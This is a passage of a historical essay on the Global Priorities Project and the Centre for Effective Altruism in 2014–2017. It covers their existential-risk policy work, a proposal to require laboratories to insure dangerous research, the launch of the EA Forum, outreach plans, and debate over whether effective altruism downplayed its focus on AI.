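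The policymakers rejected most of the ideas without looking into them further. Some would have cost the government money, and others would have cost some voters money even if they saved more for everyone else. There were also political obstacles. Disaster shelters were "too weird", more immigration was too unpopular, and farming interests could block larger crates for pigs. The ideas with the best chance were those that had almost no downside for politicians.

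Bowerman, a former climate scientist, had seen other scientists make a similar mistake. They would notice that emissions from road transport were rising, think of requiring some fuel to come from crops, and start campaigning for it without comparing it with other policies or asking who would oppose it. Bowerman thought scientists would often do better to hand an idea to a policy analyst and stay on as an adviser.

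One of the two ideas that got further was an international panel on risks from biotechnology, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Stephen Stedman, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, had already looked into this and spoken to more than 50 experts. None of the senior ones wanted to champion it, and there was little confidence that it would work. The IPCC reports what climate scientists broadly agree on, whereas biologists still disagreed about whether some dangerous experiments should happen. Biologists also had less incentive to warn about risks, because warnings would probably bring them more restrictions, whereas climate scientists had received more funding after theirs. Stedman returned the rest of the money he had received to set up the panel.

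The other idea was an inquiry by the science and technology committee of the House of Commons or the House of Lords. This was attractive because the government has to reply to such committees in writing. But the committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them, and there was little research on responses to existential risk for witnesses to describe. An inquiry would also have needed several sympathetic members, including one who would give it a lot of time.

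### Bowerman's model of policy-making

Bowerman explained these failures with a model adapted from one by the economist Herbert Simon. Bowerman's version separates responses, such as cutting emissions, from policies, such as a system of tradable permits. It also separates working out what to do from getting people to support it.

| Stage | Working out what to do | Building support |
|---|---|---|
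| 1 | Gather information | |
| 2 | Identify the problem | Form a coalition around the problem |
| 3 | Identify responses | Form a coalition around a response |
| 4 | Identify policies | Form a coalition around a policy |
| 5 | Put the policy into effect | |

Stages can overlap, and people sometimes skip one. Bowerman thought that people working on existential risk from AI were mostly still gathering information and identifying the problem, with a little work on responses and on building support, so it was too early for most of them to work on specific policies. The biotechnology panel needed a large coalition that agreed on the problem, and no such coalition existed. A parliamentary inquiry would have been useful much later, once a policy had supporters and needed a final push.

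Bowerman also listed several weaknesses in the model. It could lead people to miss easy wins, where a policy needs surprisingly few supporters. It ignores elections, wars and disasters, which can suddenly make a policy possible, and it treats the media, the public and interest groups as if they played the same role. A visible coalition can also provoke opposition. Bowerman used the model to explain failures that had already happened, so the model's fit with those failures is only weak evidence for it.

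More encouragingly, senior people were easier to reach than Bowerman had expected, and more willing to accept that new technologies posed a serious risk. The conversation then moved on to what the government should do, where Bowerman felt "we had the least to say". The September report contained a long list of proposals, but most were only a sentence or two long, and the policymakers expected CEA to develop them. Bowerman also wished the group had known more about what the government was already doing. GPP decided to concentrate on finding responses to the problem and building support for action.

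### Insurance for dangerous research

GPP developed one of the September proposals further. On 1 October, *Effective policy?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) suggested that the law should require laboratories to buy insurance if their research could cause a catastrophe. The requirement would apply first to work on pathogens that might start a pandemic. Insurers would charge more for riskier work, so laboratories would have a reason to choose safer experiments and take better precautions. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped from a British laboratory in 2007. The economic damage was high, and it could have been much worse, since an outbreak in 2001 had cost £8 billion. He thought the laboratory might have been more careful if it had been liable for some of the cost.

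Cotton-Barratt anticipated several objections. If the possible losses were too large for any insurer, the law could cap the cover at perhaps a few billion dollars. The risks might be hard to estimate, but insurers already covered terrorism, which was hard to estimate too. Universities might prefer to bear the risk themselves, but even a rich one might not be able to pay for the worst accidents.

Forum readers raised other concerns. One liked the idea but expected governments to implement it badly. Officials might label unpopular research dangerous, or allow established laboratories to carry too little insurance. Cotton-Barratt replied that this was a reason to prefer insurance to direct regulation, because a laboratory doing safe work should be able to find cheap insurance. Another reader worried that the policy would discourage research on natural pandemics. Cotton-Barratt guessed that it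 would slightly increase safe research of this kind.

The hardest objection was that insurers might have little reason to work out the right price, because they could assume that a catastrophe would never happen or that it would bankrupt them if it did. Cotton-Barratt thought insurers were more likely to charge too much, and that the system only had to be better than the existing one. But he accepted that insurance would not make laboratories bear the full cost of the worst outcomes, which GPP cared most about.

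When a reader asked whether the policy was meant for existential risks such as unfriendly AI, he said it was aimed at damage of roughly $100 million to $1 trillion. It might still help with larger risks, because some precautions prevent both small and large accidents, and because a society that takes unlikely disasters seriously will probably handle existential risks better.

GPP kept working on the idea. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) applied it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. The United States had recently paused funding for some of this research.

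### How much influence GPP had

The chapter in the Chief Scientific Adviser's report is the clearest sign that somebody in government was interested. The report was an official volume, although a notice at the front says that the contributors' views are not government policy. GPP said that its September report had led to the invitation, and that politicians and civil servants in several departments had read it. This is plausible, but the evidence is GPP's own account.

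GPP later sent the officials responsible for the UK's national risk assessment a short paper on what it thought were flaws in how the assessment measured the impact of disasters. It then met them and sent a second paper. GPP understood that the officials had made some changes in the direction it recommended, but acknowledged that other people had asked for at least some of these changes.

### Later work and closure

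Sebastian Farquhar joined GPP in January 2015 and later led its policy work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported in *Fundraising for 2017* that the team had advised the UK's aid department on choosing projects, and both Parliament and the White House on the long-term implications of AI. CEA expected one of the team's recommendations, a permanent body to monitor developments in AI, to go ahead, though others had recommended it too. It admitted that the effects of policy work are hard to assess, because many people contribute to a decision and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

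Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's last major report, *Existential Risk* (2017). Farquhar and his co-authors chose its three recommendations from more than 100 proposals, with help from over 50 researchers and policymakers. They recommended that countries agree on rules for geoengineering research, plan together for severe engineered pandemics, and build international support for reducing existential risk. None was specifically about AI, which got less than a page. *Existential Risk* said that superintelligence could destabilise politics or be too opaque and powerful to control. Like Beckstead and Ord, Farquhar and his co-authors cited a survey of experts and then warned readers to treat it with scepticism. The choice of recommendations fits Bowerman's view that AI was not yet ready for specific policies, though he had expressed that view more than two years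 earlier.

By the time the report came out, GPP had more or less ceased to exist. On 23 July 2016, MacAskill announced in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that CEA was merging four of its projects under a single management. GPP's policy work and its more theoretical research went to separate teams, and CEA expected to use the GPP name less or drop it. Later that year CEA listed GPP among its mistakes, calling it "insufficiently focused".

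The policy team stayed at CEA for only a few more months. On 1 February 2017, CEA announced in its *CEA update, February 2017* that Farquhar and the work on existential and technological risks were moving across the hall to FHI. The theoretical research remained at CEA, and Cotton-Barratt joined part-time to lead it.

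## AI on the new Forum and in public outreach

While GPP was trying to interest officials in catastrophic risks, other people in and around CEA were working on the Forum, where effective altruists could talk to each other, and EA Outreach, which tried to reach the public. They had to decide how prominent AI should be in both.

### The Forum opens

Ryan Carey announced the Forum on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning whose members had long been interested in AI risk. In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* (2014), he wrote that it would open on 10 September at effective-altruism.com and would have no institutional affiliation, at least at first. Mihai Badic designed the site, and the company Trike Apps built it in about a month from LessWrong's code. Like LessWrong, it had nested comments, notices for local meet-ups and "karma", a score based on other users' votes. It also took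 over the posts of a group blog that, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*, had run since 2012.

CEA was involved with the Forum from the start, but probably didn't take it over until 2017 or 2018. In May, Bowerman had expected to move the old blog to a new site that CEA was planning, which suggests that CEA already had some say over the blog. Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt both wrote for the Forum in its first month, and by December Bowerman's team was collaborating on it with effective altruists in Australia. At the end of 2016, CEA was still planning its own discussion forum, and put the chance of launching one in 2017 at 70 per cent. The existing Forum got new code and a dedicated team in 2018, and CEA supports it today.

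Carey expected users to discuss how to choose effective actions and to propose projects. He thought few would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would go to LessWrong. One commenter hoped for a good balance of topics, rather than AGI taking up 10 per cent of conversations and policy 1 per cent. Someone replied that a balanced forum would presumably be 99 per cent AGI. Another commenter worried that the new site would lose most of its potential if 80 per cent of its users came from LessWrong, and wanted it to attract people who already worked full-time for charities.

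In its first month the Forum gained 43 new posts, on top of about 100 from the blog. Their titles give a rough indication of whether the hopes of Carey and the commenter were met. The following count covers 10–13 September and 24 September–22 October, and excludes meet-up notices and links to other websites. A post counts as being about AI or existential risk if its title mentions either subject.

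| Period | Posts | Titles mentioning AI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Old blog, May to 1 September | 20 | 3 |
| New Forum, on the dates above | 35 | 0 |

The three posts on the old blog were the paper on AI takeoff, Ord's essay on timing and an invitation from Grace to join a reading group on *Superintelligence*. On the new Forum, Bowerman's account of lobbying and Cotton-Barratt's insurance proposal dealt with catastrophic risks, but they were about policy and neither was mainly about AI. A looser rule would include them, giving 2 posts out of 35.

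Titles don't show what people discussed in the comments, and the numbers are small. Still, Carey's expectation seems to have been right, and AGI hadn't crowded out policy. AI became less prominent when the Forum opened, probably because the old blog had relied heavily on a few researchers at CEA and FHI, while the Forum brought in more writers with other interests.

### Plans for reaching the public

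In the May plan, Bowerman divided a person's involvement in the movement into four stages.

- **Initial contact:** they hear about effective altruism and want to know more.
- **Getting involved:** they learn the principles, join the community and start to act.
- **Training up:** they gain the skills, contacts and money to do more good.
- **Sustainability:** they stay involved without burning out, and the movement survives.

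EA Outreach concentrated on the early stages. MacAskill's book, due in summer 2015, was to provide the initial contact, and a new website, effectivealtruism.org, would show readers what to do next. His contract with the American publisher required him to stay out of the US media for the first half of 2015 so that coverage would be fresh when the book appeared. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about global poverty had inspired many members, was also writing a book, and the two coordinated their campaigns.

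Besides reaching people who resembled existing members, Bowerman wanted to spend more time on "VIPs", because CEA's successes in fundraising, publicity and policy had usually depended on a surprisingly small number of influential people.

By December, EA Outreach had added plans to turn the annual summit into EA Global, with linked conferences on three continents, and to set up EA Ventures, which would help donors fund new charities and companies. It also planned a fellowship and an essay competition with 80,000 Hours. It wanted effective altruism to become so well known that anyone hosting a media discussion of charity would feel obliged to include its point of view. A donor had expressed interest in giving about half of the £139,000 that the team wanted for 2015, which left at least £62,500 to raise.

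Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) liked many of the projects but thought the list looked like "everything but the kitchen sink". Bowerman replied that the list had once been much longer, and that the team expected to drop whatever didn't work. A colleague added that most of the money would go to the two books, EA Global and EA Ventures. Hurford also couldn't see why EA Ventures belonged in an outreach project. Part of the answer was that several people had suggested such a fund, nobody else wanted to lead it, and Kerry Vaughan, who worked with Bowerman, was keen to.

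Hurford then asked how CEA knew that MacAskill's articles criticising the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral fundraiser, had raised £10,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worms. Bowerman said that the charity asked donors how they had heard of it. At the time of the coverage, many more than usual had mentioned online media, and a few had named the articles. His team had also sent thousands of visitors to GiveWell's website. About 1 in 200 of GiveWell's new visitors gave money, and the average gift was $1,000, which works out at $5 a visitor. But Bowerman thought that visitors who came from news articles would be less likely to give large amounts, and he accepted that money was an imprecise measure of what outreach achieved.

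Hurford worried that CEA might become a single point of failure. Bowerman replied that the planned reforms would make it easier for projects to leave. Another staff member disagreed with the premise, saying that GiveWell had grown faster than CEA and that a smaller share of the people working on effective altruism were at CEA than ever before.

CEA merged EA Outreach with other projects in July 2016, and a new community and outreach division took over its work. By then MacAskill's book had been published as *Doing Good Better*. CEA reported sales of nearly 23,000 copies in Britain, America and Germany over the previous 12 months, about two thirds of them in Britain. Since July 2015, 143 people, or 12 per cent of those taking the Giving What We Can pledge, had first heard of that organisation from the book. CEA believed that most of the book's value came from introductions to influential people,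 much as Bowerman had expected. One such introduction led to a gift of $700,000 to a charity that the donor thought was four times as effective as their previous choice. EA Global had more than 1,000 attendees in 2016, compared with 180 at the 2014 summit.

### Too weird or too mainstream

Bowerman also wanted somebody to look after the movement's image, because its reputation would probably form early and be hard to change. He worried that the movement might become "too weird", for example through a "sole focus on existential risks from artificial intelligence", or so mainstream that people thought giving 1 per cent of their income to Oxfam counted as effective altruism. He also worried that a single cause might dominate the movement, or that it might seem aggressive or unwelcoming.

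Cotton-Barratt had a similar concern about research. He told Grace in March that long-run effects were very important, and that people interested in prioritisation tended to think they mattered most. But he also wanted to persuade others to compare causes carefully, and speculative research was less persuasive. Grace summarised his concern as being that focusing too strongly on the long run "will cause others to write us off".

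Vice interviewed Bowerman and MacAskill for *What's the Smartest Way to Give Money to Charity?*, which appeared after the August summit. Bowerman explained that the movement wasn't tied to any specific cause. The examples were guide dogs, malaria, blindness in poor countries and bankers who gave away their salaries. The article doesn't mention AI or existential risk.

But Bowerman and his team publicised AI as well as poverty, though they seem to have presented poverty as the typical concern of effective altruism and AI as a subject for FHI and GPP. In the same plan where he warned about seeming weird, Bowerman said he would spend part of the next few weeks coordinating the media launch of the report on unprecedented technological risks. By December his team was also advising FHI on how to make media discussion of AI more accurate.

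### What members supported

Giving What We Can had to deal with the breadth of the movement more directly. Its pledge included a sentence about doing good in the developing world, and its website was about poverty. In October, Michelle Hutchinson asked members whether to broaden the pledge (*Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, 2014). The two books might soon bring in many people, and she thought it would help to give them one standard, concrete thing to do. Giving a tenth of their income was a good candidate, but the pledge would have to suit people with other causes.

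People worried about AI had less to gain from the change than donors to animal charities did. As Hutchinson pointed out, the existing pledge already covered future people, and some members already thought that preventing catastrophes was the best way to help. Giving What We Can would still evaluate only poverty charities, and its website and events would still be about poverty.

Some members didn't like this combination. One objector in the discussion of the pledge thought poverty was a good way to engage people and had been vital to the organisation's growth, and that a vaguer promise might be easier to ignore. Another doubted new wording would make much difference to animal advocates if everything else on the website was about poverty. Someone explaining the proposed wording said the sentence about the developing world had been cut because keeping it in a pledge open to all causes might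 seem "duplicitous", although they weren't convinced it would be. Giving What We Can adopted a cause-neutral pledge late that year.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, has the best figures on what effective altruists supported. Wildeford posted the results in March 2015. Of 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists, 579 supported work on poverty, 332 supported work on risks from AI and 296 supported work on animals. Respondents could choose several causes. The gap between poverty and AI was wider in donations. In 2013, 211 people had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was still the fourth most popular charity.

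These figures probably overstate support for AI work. The survey team advertised on LessWrong, but not on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or GiveWell. Nearly a third of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, and LessWrong users were more likely to support work on existential risk. Readers of the survey post found other problems, such as corrupted entries and an option that combined "rationality" with improving science. One also objected to calling poverty a clear leader, because support for the movement's main causes differed by no more than about a factor of two, and this reader would not have been shocked by a factor of ten.

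Even if the true share of AI supporters was half of the 41 per cent in the sample, AI was a common interest among effective altruists in 2014, though the *Vice* article gave no indication of this.

### The charge of bait and switch

Critics later argued that this contrast was deliberate. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student in Antwerp, examined 4,836 public documents by people and organisations connected with the movement in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. Gleiberman concluded that effective altruism had two versions from the start, a public one about giving to the global poor and a core one about AI and existential risk. According to the paper, the leaders used the public version to gain credibility and find recruits.

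On this view, nobody had to lie, because the same phrases served both purposes. Newcomers took "impartiality" to mean caring about people however far away they lived, while committed members took it to mean caring about people however far in the future they lived. Someone could move from one meaning to the other in small steps, each seeming to follow from the last, and end up working on something very different from what had attracted them. Donors and recruits who didn't know what the leaders thought most important couldn't consider it when deciding whether to join.

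Gleiberman found support for this in old forum threads. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, advised the group that became 80,000 Hours to talk publicly about saving lives and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it raised visibility and eventually brought more people to existential risk. Beckstead had presented himself in the media as a campaigner against poverty while writing a thesis about the far future.

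In 2014, Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt both worried about putting people off. The day before the Forum opened, its organisers posted 11 introductory essays, including Singer's argument that letting distant people die is like letting a child drown in front of you. Others covered GiveWell's top charities, animals and careers. None of the titles mentions AI or existential risk.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a much harsher version of Gleiberman's criticism in *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), published on the technology blog *Techdirt*. Weiss-Blatt claimed that the founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Much of the evidence is the same as Gleiberman's, and it doesn't establish that there was such a plan. Yudkowsky didn't speak for CEA, and CEA's description of recruitment as a funnel, which both critics cite, dates from 2018. MacAskill commented in 2012 that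 new members often started with poverty and were later convinced by the arguments about existential risk. That comment can be read as a plan, but also as an accurate description of what was happening to MacAskill's friends.

The AI work wasn't secret. GPP published the takeoff paper on the movement's own blog, under its authors' names. The technological risk report was written for the government, and Bowerman's worries about weirdness appeared in a public post. Gleiberman accepted much of this, describing the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and did not doubt that everyone involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

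Giving What We Can was larger than GPP, and most people in the survey supported work on poverty, so poverty was not just a front. One Forum user replied to Gleiberman that the ambiguity was inherent in the idea of doing as much good as possible. People who think the far future is impossible to influence will probably end up supporting global health, while those who think it is important and can be influenced may end up working on AI.

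These replies answer the accusation of secrecy better than the complaint about emphasis. A paper on a specialist blog does little to inform someone who has only read a magazine article. Hutchinson (2016), in *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, acknowledged that the organisation's choice to talk mainly about poverty might seem surprising. The next post in the series, *Why poverty*, explained that fighting poverty was relatively uncontroversial, that the evidence for the charities was strong, and that the staff needed to understand the charities they recommended. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a message, and the organisation stated them openly. But one reader who followed many of the movement's websites was "extremely surprised" to learn that Giving What We Can was cause neutral, and had seen no hint of it outside the pledge.

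By 2019, a guide for local groups advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes, so that people who came for global poverty wouldn't feel misled when they arrived at an event about AI. More recently, AI safety has needed less help from effective altruism to find recruits. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.
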